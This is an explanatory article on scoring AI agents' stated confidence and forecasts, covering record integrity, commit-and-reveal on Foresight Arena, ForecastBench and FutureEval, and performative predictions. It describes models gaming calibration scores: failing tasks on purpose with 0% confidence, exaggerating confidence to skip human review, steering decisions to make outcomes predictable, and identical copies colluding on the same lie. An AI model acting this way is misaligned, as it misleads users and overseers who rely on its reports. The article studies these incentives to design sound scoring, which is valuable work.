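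In separate experiments on recorded attempts at online shopping tasks, the choice of calibration reward made little difference to AUROC. The Brier reward, which is proper, gave 0.86, and a penalty on the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, which is not proper, gave 0.84. These similar scores don't show that using a proper reward is unimportant, because exaggerated confidence numbers can have the same AUROC as honest ones.

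Even knowing which tasks are hard is useful to a user. In ALFWorld, when a trained agent's early confidence was in its top tenth, 56% to 66% of attempts succeeded, compared with 49% for the untrained agent. But these numbers would be of little help in choosing between two attempts at the same task.

### Does the confidence depend on the question or on the model?

A model that states low confidence on a hard question may have learned about the question rather than about itself. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues reused an early checkpoint's confidence for later checkpoints, which shows how good a Brier score can be without any information about the later model.

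The table compares the reused numbers on trivia questions with the fresh, consistency-based estimates and with a constant forecast equal to the later checkpoints' average accuracy.

| Model | Constant forecast | Reused confidence | Fresh confidence | Reused, contrast sets | Fresh, contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.234 | 0.161 | 0.140 | 0.250 | 0.212 |
| Marin 8B | 0.194 | 0.146 | 0.115 | 0.250 | 0.172 |
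| Olmo 3 32B | 0.193 | 0.137 | 0.112 | 0.250 | 0.179 |

The reused numbers had about 60% to 80% of the fresh estimates' advantage over the constant forecast. For Olmo 3 7B, the reused numbers were better calibrated than the fresh estimates, with an expected calibration error of 0.033 against 0.069.

The last two columns use the contrast sets, where exactly one of two checkpoints is right, so the corrected value of the reused confidence is always 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The contrast sets for trivia contained only about 11% to 16% of the questions. The two checkpoints were both right or both wrong on the rest, so a method based only on question difficulty could do well on most of the test.

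Methods with similar overall results can differ more when a model's knowledge changes. On questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the fresh estimates for Marin 8B had an AUROC of 0.886. The researchers also used the later checkpoints' own answers to train an add-on that states a confidence from 0 to 9, and its AUROC was 0.890. On the contrast sets, the AUROC fell to 0.760 for the fresh estimates and 0.825 for the add-on.

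Wang, Hofweber and colleagues also trained such add-ons on early checkpoints and applied them to later ones. Sometimes these add-ons responded well to what the later model had learned, and sometimes they did worse than simply asking an early checkpoint to judge the later one's answers. An add-on trained on the last checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B had an AUROC of 0.885 on that checkpoint but only 0.671 on one from a tenth of the way through pre-training. An add-on trained on that early checkpoint scored 0.860 on it and 0.870 on the last. So two quite different ways of estimating confidence performed almost equally well on the last checkpoint.

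In another experiment, the researchers trained a single add-on on two checkpoints, with real outcomes for the earlier one and random outcomes for the later one. Its performance generally collapsed on the later checkpoint but did not decline on the earlier one. A good score at one checkpoint therefore does not show that the same method will work at the next.

A good result on a contrast set does not prove self-knowledge, because a separate model that can answer the question correctly can also tell which checkpoint is correct. The researchers tested this with a verifier built on Qwen3-8B, which was given only the question and the proposed answer. On the contrast sets for Olmo 3 7B, it did about as well as the add-on trained on the later checkpoints. For the stronger models, it did worse than the add-on because it could answer fewer of the questions correctly.

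These experiments used pre-training checkpoints, which cannot reliably state their confidence without extra training, so they do not directly test the confidence numbers an ordinary agent writes. Hathidara came closer to that case by comparing attempts at the same task, and also found that the agent knew more about the tasks than about its own attempts. Neither result implies dishonesty. An agent that judges a task only by its difficulty can honestly report that judgment. But an agent that knows its current attempt has gone wrong can hide this by reporting the usual success rate for such tasks, and its record could still be well calibrated.

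## What must a record contain for its score to mean anything?

A published Brier score measures how well an agent predicts only if the record contains every prediction the agent made and the developer did not alter the record after the events.

### What each entry needs

An entry in a usable record has five parts:

- a prediction that nobody can change once the outcome is known
- the time at which the agent made it
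- the stated probability, as a number
- a resolution rule, written in advance, for what counts as the event happening
- a source for the outcome that neither the agent nor its developer controls

The prediction "80% that the program will work" leaves out what counts as working, the deadline, and who decides. A stranger could check "80% that the program will pass all 40 of the project's tests by 6 p.m. on Friday, according to the project's own server." A written rule for deciding the outcome matters most in borderline cases. If the program passes 38 tests and nobody wrote down what "work" means, a developer whose agent predicted 90% can call this a success and take a penalty of 0.01 instead of 0.81, while one whose agent predicted 20% can call it a failure and take 0.04 instead of 0.64.

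### Five ways to get a flattering score

In the ten-prediction record from the first section, the largest penalty came from an event that the agent gave a 90% chance but that did not happen.

Backdating means writing or changing an entry after the event. If the developer changes that 90% to 10%, the penalty for the entry falls from 0.81 to 0.01, and the Brier score falls from 0.17 to 0.09.

Deleting the entry works almost as well. The nine remaining predictions score 0.10, and all of them are genuine, so an auditor who checks each one will find nothing wrong. If the developer also deletes the 30% prediction for the event that happened, the remaining eight score 0.05.

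A developer can also leave the record intact and add easy questions. Forecasters' average Brier scores depend on which events they choose to predict, as *An IRT forecasting model* points out. Suppose the agent adds 90 predictions about near certainties, such as whether a large company will still exist next week, and gives 99% to the right answer each time. The whole record's score falls to 0.017. If the answer to half of the new questions is "no", the base rate stays at 50% and the skill score rises from 0.32 to 0.93, although the agent is no better at the original ten questions.

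An agent that judges its own outcomes can appear perfectly calibrated when it isn't. If it gives each of ten tasks a 90% chance of success and completes six, its score should be 0.33. If it marks nine as complete, its score is 0.09 and its recorded success rate matches its predictions. Judges with no stake in the result also make mistakes. If a judge gets 5% of outcomes wrong at random, a forecaster that is always certain and always right will score about 0.05 instead of 0.

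The answers to test questions may be in the model's training data. An agent that would score 0.17 on new questions scores 0.10 if it remembers the answers to 40% of the test and assigns them 99% probability. Excluding questions older than the model's training cutoff helps, but developers often know that date only roughly, and later stages of training can add newer information. Another defense is to write new questions and keep them private. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 200 multiple-choice questions. Reusing the questions weakens this protection, because testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer. Questions about events that have not happened yet avoid the problem, as long as the agent answers before the event.

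### Commit-and-reveal

Publishing a prediction on a dated public page can prove that it existed by that date, but competitors could then copy it. Commit-and-reveal lets forecasters lock in their predictions without showing them. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use it in Foresight Arena, where AI agents forecast yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

The method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly find a different text that gives it too. A round works as follows:

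1. Foresight Arena publishes about seven questions and a deadline.
2. The agent chooses a probability for each question and generates a long random secret. It hashes the round number, the probabilities and the secret together.
3. Before the deadline, the agent posts the hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can edit afterwards. This is the commitment.
4. At the deadline, the system stores the market's current prices as the forecasts to beat.
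5. The agent then reveals its probabilities and its secret. A program on the blockchain hashes them again and accepts them only if the result matches the commitment.
6. Once the markets resolve, the program reads the outcomes from the system that Polymarket itself uses, and calculates the scores.

The secret stops competitors from guessing the predictions. If an agent used only multiples of 5%, each question would have 21 possible answers, and a set of seven questions would have about 1.8 billion possible combinations. Without the secret, a computer could hash them all and find the one that matched.

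Developers now can't backdate predictions or judge their own outcomes. But a commitment proves only that one set of predictions existed before the deadline, not that the developer made no others. Anyone can register an agent in Foresight Arena with a free cryptographic key, and the limit of one commitment per round applies to each agent, not each developer. A developer could register 128 agents and have each answer a round of seven questions with a different combination of 0% and 100%, and one of them would get a perfect Brier score of 0.

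Longer records make this trick harder but do not rule it out. Suppose a developer runs 20 agents for a year, each exactly as good as the market, with independent errors. There is a 64% chance that at least one beats the market by a margin that passes the usual 5% test. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that agents cannot report their records selectively. This is true under a single key, where a reader can also see when an agent skipped a round or never revealed a commitment, but the ledger does not show which other keys belong to the same developer.

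To rule out omissions, someone other than the developer has to set the list of questions, count the unanswered ones, and know how many agents each developer entered.

### How many predictions are enough?

Foresight Arena measures an agent's edge as the market's Brier score minus the agent's. If an event has probability q, the market says m and the agent says p, the difference between their penalties on that event has variance

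4q(1 − q)(m − p)²

An agent that copies the market has no variance and no edge. For other agents, the number of independent predictions needed to detect an edge e is about

n = (2.487 / e)² × 4q(1 − q)(m − p)²

The constant 2.487 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring an edge that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The table shows the results for events with a 50% chance and an agent whose forecasts differ from the market's by 15 percentage points.

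| Edge in Brier score | Resolved predictions | Rounds of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 348 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 199 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 796 |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of predictions needed to detect it. An edge of 0.02 takes about 350 predictions, more than most published records of a single agent contain for any one subject. Leading models may differ from each other by less than 0.02.

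The number of predictions needed also depends on the size of the disagreement. If the agent states the exact probability and the market is wrong by d, the edge is d², and the formula reduces to about 6.2/d² for events near 50%. An agent that correctly departs from the market by 15 points needs about 275 predictions to show it, and one that correctly departs by 5 points needs about 2,500. All these numbers hold only if the events are independent, and seven markets about the same election provide much less information than seven unrelated ones.

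With few questions, a forecaster can score better than a much more skilled one. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster with substantial random errors beats a perfect one 24% of the time when they compete on 50 questions.

Foresight Arena has not yet produced a record that could settle such comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a 50-round live evaluation of five leading models in the abstract of their April 2026 paper, but they explain in the results section that the scores come from a simulation, that the model names are placeholders, and that live results will follow. The scores are therefore not evidence about any real model. They do illustrate the sample-size problem. Three simulated agents had better information than the market and beat it by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of these leads was statistically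 significant after about 350 predictions.

### Missing answers and missing outcomes

Some gaps in a record are nobody's fault. An agent may refuse to answer or write something that a program can't read, and some questions never resolve. Dropping these entries is safe only if the gaps have nothing to do with how well the agent would have scored on those questions.

Models tend to refuse questions that are hard for them, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal or an unreadable answer as a random choice among the four options with 25% confidence, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Suppose a model scores 0.05 on 150 questions and refuses 50 others, on which it would have scored 0.35. Dropping the refusals gives 0.05, and the rule gives 0.084. Answering all 200 questions would have given 0.125, so the model still scores better by refusing than by answering overconfidently.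 That seems fair, since a model that refuses doesn't mislead anyone.

The rule treats every refusal as ignorance, which is not always right. Most refusals in the test were responses to questions such as what the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel is, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues attribute most of those refusals to copyright. A model that knows the word but will not quote it gets the same score as one that is guessing.

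Outcomes can also be missing in a biased way. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether a different event will happen by December 31, and each event has a 30% chance. By the end of June, 15 of the events have happened. The other 85 questions are still open, because "no" becomes certain only at the deadline. An agent that correctly said 30% every time scores 0.49 on the resolved questions, and an agent that said 90% every time scores 0.01. At the end of the year, their scores are 0.21 and 0.57. Scoring only the questions whose deadlines have passed prevents this bias. Foresight Arena leaves out markets that are unresolved at the time of scoring, so its early scores could have it.

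### Step-by-step predictions and unfinished tasks

An agent that works through a long task can state its chance of success at every step. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, published a score for such sequences in May 2026, which they call the Trajectory Proper Score. In its Brier form, with Fₜ for the probability stated at step t and o for the final outcome, it is

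Σ wₜ(Fₜ − o)²

The weights wₜ are positive, add up to 1, and do not depend on the agent's reports. Because each report has its own penalty, the agent does best by stating its current belief at every step.

Honest reports may not minimize the expected penalty if an analyst averages them before scoring. Suppose a task starts with a 50% chance of success, and after one step the agent knows that the chance has risen to 80%. Honest reports average 65%, which has an expected penalty of 0.1825. If the agent instead reports 100% at the second step, the average is 75% and the expected penalty falls to 0.1625.

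By default, Raghu and colleagues give early steps more weight because errors there can affect everything that follows. In a three-step task, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Raghu and colleagues prove that honesty is optimal for tasks of a fixed length, but in their experiments the weights depend on how long each attempt lasted. If failures take longer than successes, an agent can gain by overstating its chance of success. For example, when successes take 10 steps and failures take 30, the first report has a weight of 0.18 in a success and 0.06 in a failure. An agent that believes its chance of success is 50% would then get the best expected score on that report by saying 74%. Weights that don't depend on the outcome would remove this incentive to overstate.

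Many attempts have no outcome because they reach a limit on the number of steps. If q is the chance that the agent would have succeeded by continuing, the exact method replaces the unknown penalty with its expected value:

q(Fₜ − 1)² + (1 − q)Fₜ²

Researchers can estimate q, the probability that an unfinished attempt would have succeeded, by restarting the agent many times from the point where it stopped, but this takes a lot of compute. Setting q to zero takes much less, but it counts every unfinished attempt as a failure. If q is really 0.3, a report of 40% should have a penalty of 0.22 and a report of 0% a penalty of 0.30. Setting q to zero changes these penalties to 0.16 and 0, so the worse report gets the lower penalty.

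Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that counting attempts that reach the limit as failures rewards an agent for predicting a different outcome, whether it will succeed before the limit. For many users, that prediction is more useful. If the resolution rule is "completes the task within 30 steps", an attempt that reaches the limit has failed, so no outcome is missing.

Both methods assume that the stop itself carries no extra information about success. This holds for a fixed step limit but not for a monitor that ends attempts because they look hopeless.

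The researchers tried the score on 500 attempts at WebShop, a simulated online store, by the open model Gemma 4 31B. They excluded 192 attempts that ended because the model's output was malformed. Of the other 308, 145 reached the step limit before finishing. These lasted three times as long as the finished attempts, which suggests that the tasks were harder, yet the model's average stated confidence was almost the same in both groups. Someone who scored only the finished attempts would not see that the model stayed as confident on the apparently harder tasks.

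Counting the unfinished attempts as failures improved the average logarithmic score of the recalibrated confidence from −0.816 to −0.657 (higher is better), although the agent had not performed any better. The recalibrated probabilities were low enough that an assumed failure usually incurred only a small penalty. For a different confidence measure, which averaged above 50%, the same change lowered the score by 2.07.

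The 192 exclusions are harder to justify if the score is meant to judge the agent. Raghu and colleagues excluded these attempts because malformed output probably correlates with failure, which breaks their assumption about stops. But that correlation is also a reason to count them, as Confidence Bench does, since a user whose agent crashes didn't get what they asked for. The score describes only the attempts in which the model kept to the required format.

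### ForecastBench and FutureEval

Two public records come close to meeting all the requirements. In both, the organizers choose questions about future events, and outside sources determine most of the outcomes.

ForecastBench draws 1,000 questions every two weeks, according to a presentation by its team, *ForecastBench* (2025). The questions come from prediction markets, forecasting platforms, and templates applied to databases of, for example, stock prices or armed conflicts. A system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts.

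The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* reports that superforecasters still led early in 2026, with a Brier score of 0.086 against 0.103 for the best AI systems. By July, the best system, from the company Cassi AI, had matched them. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are quite compatible with equal accuracy. The institute reported p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which more often call for judgment about one-off events.

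The leaderboard shows a "Brier Index", which is 100 × (1 − √BS), so a Brier score of 0.25 becomes 50% and a perfect score becomes 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute first described the index as strictly proper, but after a reader questioned this, it agreed that the description was a mistake and said the ranking was unaffected. For a single prediction, the square root turns the penalty into the distance between the report and the outcome, which does not favor honest reports.

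Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the comparison with humans is extrapolated rather than head-to-head, because it relies on the adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result, but the institute also warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a participant's objection that, with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human mark by luck. This is the same problem as with the 20 agents, although here every entry is listed.

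The adjustment can also change scores that should stay the same. *The copier line* found that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the reference value used to convert scores into the index had changed. Their difficulty-adjusted score had not changed since July 2024. Index values from different dates are therefore not comparable, and a developer tracking an agent should compare systems on the same date. The same analysis found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

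FutureEval, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, needs no such adjustment when it compares humans with AI, because both answer the same questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyzes the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and the organizers hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots could not copy them. The organizers chose the team of ten bots for the comparison by their results on the other questions. Choosing them by their results on the shared 99 would have favored lucky bots and made the team look better than it was.

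FutureEval uses peer scores, which compare each forecaster with the others on the same question, instead of the Brier score. It ranks bots by the sum of these scores, not the average. One bot's average would have put it in the top five, but it had answered only 51 questions and finished 41st. Metaculus explains that the sum gives bots a reason to answer more questions, which also makes the ranking less dependent on luck.

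| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well. The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, but this does not prove the teams are equal. In spring, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest lead for either team. In the summer results, which Wilson published on December 1, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

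A good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but reports that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A prediction about what follows an event also cannot be scored if the event never happens. Partly for this reason, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game that they can replay from the same saved position with one thing changed.

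## When does the score reward a false prediction?

Even if its record is complete and unaltered, an agent can sometimes improve its Brier score, or gain something it values more, by reporting a probability it does not believe. The proof that honesty gives the best expected score assumes that the agent cannot influence the event and wants only a low expected score. Both assumptions can be false for AI agents.

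### Predictions that change the outcome

If a widely trusted AI system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the failure more likely. Researchers call predictions that affect their own outcomes performative. McCarthy's 1956 work on proper scores explicitly excluded them, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

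Suppose that announcing a probability r gives the event a chance of q = 0.2 + 0.6r. A report is honest in this setting if the agent still believes it after announcing it, which requires r = 0.2 + 0.6r. Only 0.5 meets this condition. The expected Brier score of an announcement is

(r − q)² + q(1 − q) = 0.25 − 0.2(r − 0.5)²

| Announcement | Resulting chance | Penalty for the false report | Remaining uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
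|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.006 | 0.236 | 0.242 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest report has the worst expected score of any report. Announcing 1 overstates the event's chance by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the expected score, but it also makes the event easier to predict, which lowers the score by 0.09.

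*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that changing the scoring rule can't fully solve this problem. For every strictly proper score, there are situations where exactly one report is honest but a different report has a better expected score. If the curve relating the announced probability to the event's actual probability is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the report with the best expected score is almost never honest.

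They also showed that the error has a limit. Suppose that moving the report by one percentage point moves the event's chance by at most L points. For a yes-or-no event, the report with the best expected Brier score then differs from the resulting chance by at most L times the report's distance from 0.5, and so by at most L/2. For example, if a report of r makes the chance 0.24 + 0.2r, the honest report is 0.3, because it results in a chance of 0.3. The report that scores best is about 0.23, which results in a chance of about 0.29, but it improves the expected score only from 0.210 to 0.207. A weak influence therefore causes a modest distortion, usually toward whichever of 0 and 1 is closer.

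For events with two outcomes, other proper scores can make the error as small as desired, but they must penalize the same misstatement far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. This imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

There can also be several honest reports. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether there will be a run on a bank, and 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if predicted. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the score rewards 10% and 90% equally, and both more than 60%, even though a bank run is improbable at 10% and probable at 90%.

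A model trained only on questions that have already resolved has no direct incentive to influence events, because its predictions can't change those outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways that attempts to influence events could still arise. For example, a model might search for the prediction with the best expected score, or developers might keep the models that score best after deployment.

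Retraining can lead a model back to honest predictions if each round treats the last round's outcomes as fixed. In the first example, an announcement of 0.9 produces a chance of 0.74. A model retrained to match that frequency announces 0.74, which produces a chance of 0.64. The next round lowers the chance to 0.59, and further rounds move it toward 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several procedures of this kind converge to honest predictions under suitable conditions.

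### Predictions about each option

A forecaster can avoid influencing an outcome through people's reactions by predicting what would happen under each option they could choose in response. But the forecaster can then influence which option they choose.

Hudson gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No prediction can be honest, because any number up to 70% leads to a risk of 90%, and any higher number leads to a risk of 20%. The prediction with the best expected score is 70%, so the patient doesn't get the extra care.

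Suppose the hospital instead asks for two predictions and chooses the option with the lower predicted risk.

| Predicted risk without care | Predicted risk with care | Hospital's choice | Actual risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | Extra care | 20% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 95% | No extra care | 90% | 0.09 |

The false prediction in the second row never counts against the forecaster, because the hospital never tries that option. The prediction that is scored is perfectly accurate. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that if a forecast may influence the choice in any way, ordinary scoring rules cannot guarantee honest predictions, even about the option that people choose.

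One of their remedies removes the reward for making events predictable. Suppose the same forecast r applies to n independent cases, and a share f of the events happen. The forecaster's penalty is

(f − r)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for the gap that chance alone would produce, so the average penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the actual probability. In the first example, the expected penalty would be 0 for announcing 0.5 and 0.04 for announcing 1. The correction requires at least two cases with the same forecast, so it can't be used for a one-off event such as the failure of a particular bank.

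Another remedy is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, and to add a proper score too small to affect which option the forecaster wants. The hospital could pay mainly for survival. Hudson objects that this requires the decision-maker to put a value on every outcome, which is often difficult.

### Joint scoring rules

Hudson proposes having two or more agents compete. Each agent's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. Steering the hospital toward a predictable option no longer helps an agent's score, because it makes the prediction easier for every agent.

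Suppose two agents both falsely predict a 95% risk with extra care. The hospital withholds the extra care, and both agents get a joint score of 0. Now suppose one agent switches to the honest 20%. If the hospital acts on the most favorable prediction for each option, the patient gets the extra care. The honest agent's expected Brier penalty is then 0.16 and its rival's is 0.72, so the honest agent wins by 0.56. Both agents telling the same lie is therefore not an equilibrium, because either could gain by changing its report alone.

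Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker chooses the best option and the predictions about it are honest. No other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this. The theorem assumes that all agents know the true probabilities, that each responds optimally to the others, and that the options cover every way the predictions could affect the outcome. Predictions about rejected options may still be somewhat inaccurate.

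The scheme also depends on each agent wanting to beat the others. If two agents tell the same lie, neither loses anything, so copies of one model with a shared purpose could keep lying.

Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker. Hudson deliberately let the networks exploit their influence on the decision during training. With an ordinary score, the networks became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but their overall accuracy improved at first and then fell, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With joint scoring, both overall accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

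In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Joint scoring of two slightly different predictions from the same network reduced the manipulation faster and further than simply removing the incentive for it. The main results also held with the Brier score in place of the logarithmic score. The competing predictions came from a single network, so the experiments provide little evidence about agents with different information, a case Hudson leaves to future work.

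### Failing on purpose

An agent that predicts its own success can make the outcome predictable without influencing anyone else. If a coding agent has a 60% chance of completing a task and predicts 60%, its expected Brier score is 0.24. If it writes no code and predicts a 0% chance of success, its score is a perfect 0.

The 0% prediction is honest, because the agent knows it will fail. But a user who takes it as a judgment of how hard the task is will be misled, and won't get any code.

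Damani and colleagues found that training on the Brier score alone can teach a model to give useless answers with 0% confidence. Their model answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly after being trained for correct answers. When they trained it further on only the Brier score, it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero, and its Brier score was 0.00. When they instead applied the Brier reward only to the text in which the model analyzed its uncertainty and stated its confidence, its accuracy was 62% and its Brier score was 0.24.

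RLCR removes the incentive to fail by adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer. If p is the chance of success, this raises the expected reward of an honest attempt from −p(1 − p) to p².

The size of the correctness reward matters. If the Brier penalty has a weight of w, the expected reward of an honest attempt is

p − wp(1 − p)

If the Brier penalty has a weight of 2, the expected reward for trying and predicting honestly is negative whenever the agent's chance of success, p, is below 0.5. The agent then does better by failing on purpose and predicting that failure. A logarithmic penalty with a weight of 1 has the same effect whenever p is below about 0.65.

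| Chance of success | Brier only | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus double Brier | Correctness plus logarithmic | Deliberate failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, give a test for proper rewards of this kind. When confidence is almost zero, a correct answer must receive at least as high a reward as a wrong one. With a Brier weight of 1, both receive about 0. With a weight of 2, the correct answer receives about −1 and the wrong one about 0, so the reward fails the test.

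Training Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with the Brier score alone as the reward reduced its accuracy to almost zero on every dataset, and so did training it with the logarithmic score alone. The table shows accuracy for the other rewards on a version of HotpotQA in which the easy questions come with all the evidence, and the harder ones lack some or all of it.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
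|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts for a model that gives up when it expects to be wrong. But models did not always fail when the reward gave them an incentive to. The same reward barely changed accuracy on one mathematics dataset and reduced it to almost zero on another.

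Damani and colleagues had seen a similar collapse in a guessing game they designed to have very uncertain answers. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then guessed the next draw and stated its confidence. It could decline to guess by answering −1 with 0% confidence, but that answer counted as wrong.

| Reward | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
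| Correctness plus Brier (RLCR) | 34.4% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model trained with the logarithmic penalty almost always declined to answer. Someone who compared only Brier scores or calibration errors would conclude it was the better forecaster. But with the same penalty on HotpotQA, the model kept trying to answer and reached 59.5% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.22.

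### When the report has other uses

People act on an agent's stated confidence, and the agent may care about what they do. Suppose it gains kr from reporting r, for example because users are more likely to choose an agent that sounds sure of itself. It then wants to minimize

(r − p)² + p(1 − p) − kr

where p is its belief. The best report is

r = p + k/2

or 1 if this is greater than 1. If k is 0.2, an agent that believes 0.6 reports 0.7. The exaggeration worsens its expected Brier score by 0.01 but earns a benefit of 0.02.

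Any benefit makes some exaggeration worthwhile, because the penalty for a tiny misstatement is close to zero. Multiplying the weight of the Brier score by 10 would divide the exaggeration by 10 without eliminating it. If k is negative, the agent understates its chances, perhaps to get more time or an easier task.

In practice, the benefit often comes all at once when the report reaches a threshold. Suppose a company accepts an agent's work without review if the agent reports at least a 90% chance of success, and the agent values acceptance as much as an improvement of B in its Brier score. An agent that believes p, below 0.9, does best by reporting 0.9 if

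(0.9 − p)² < B

If B is 0.04, the agent exaggerates whenever its belief is between 0.7 and 0.9. Even if B is only 0.01, it exaggerates from 0.8 upward.

The effect on the company can be large even if the score hardly changes. Suppose the agent's beliefs are correct and evenly spread from 0 to 1, and B is 0.04.

| | Honest reports | Exaggerated reports |
|---|---|---|
| Work accepted without review | 10% | 30% |
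| Failure rate of that work | 5% | 15% |
| Unreviewed failures as a share of all tasks | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Brier score | 0.167 | 0.169 |

The company accepts nine times as many failures without review, but the Brier score worsens by less than 0.003. The change is small because the agent reports honestly on four fifths of its tasks and exaggerates by at most 0.2 on the rest.

Skipping review can also make the recorded outcomes wrong. Suppose the company records accepted work as successful unless someone finds a fault, and only half of the faults are found. A task with a 70% chance of success then has an 85% chance of being recorded as a success if it skips review. Reporting 90% to avoid review gives an expected score of 0.13, compared with 0.21 for an honest 70% that leads to review, so the agent gains by exaggerating even if it cares only about its score. The company can remove this second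 incentive by thoroughly checking a random sample of tasks, chosen without regard to the reports, and scoring only those.

### Prizes for the best score

Forecasting contests usually reward the forecasters with the best scores, so a contestant may care more about its rank than its score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters who give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, so it puts its chance of winning at 20%. Reporting 0.95 instead would raise that chance to 80%, because it would then win if the event happens. This would worsen its expected Brier score by only 0.0225.

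Longer contests can have the same problem. Suppose ten forecasters all correctly believe that each of ten independent events has a 70% chance of happening. If they all report this honestly, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of winning a random tiebreak. If one of them instead reports 80% for every event, it has a 38% chance of winning outright, because it wins whenever at least eight of the events happen, even though its expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than everyone else's.

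Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) found in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* that forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival should typically exaggerate their predictions toward 0 or 1. People do adjust their forecasts to win. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games. He modeled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then looked for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

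An AI agent can exaggerate in this way even if winning isn't its goal. A developer who trains many versions of a model and keeps the one that tops a leaderboard is in effect running a contest, and the winner may be a version that exaggerated and was lucky.

Exaggeration does not always make the forecasts less useful as a group. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model in which a simple average of competitive forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They add that more sophisticated methods of combining forecasts usually beat simple averages and can make use of honest reports.

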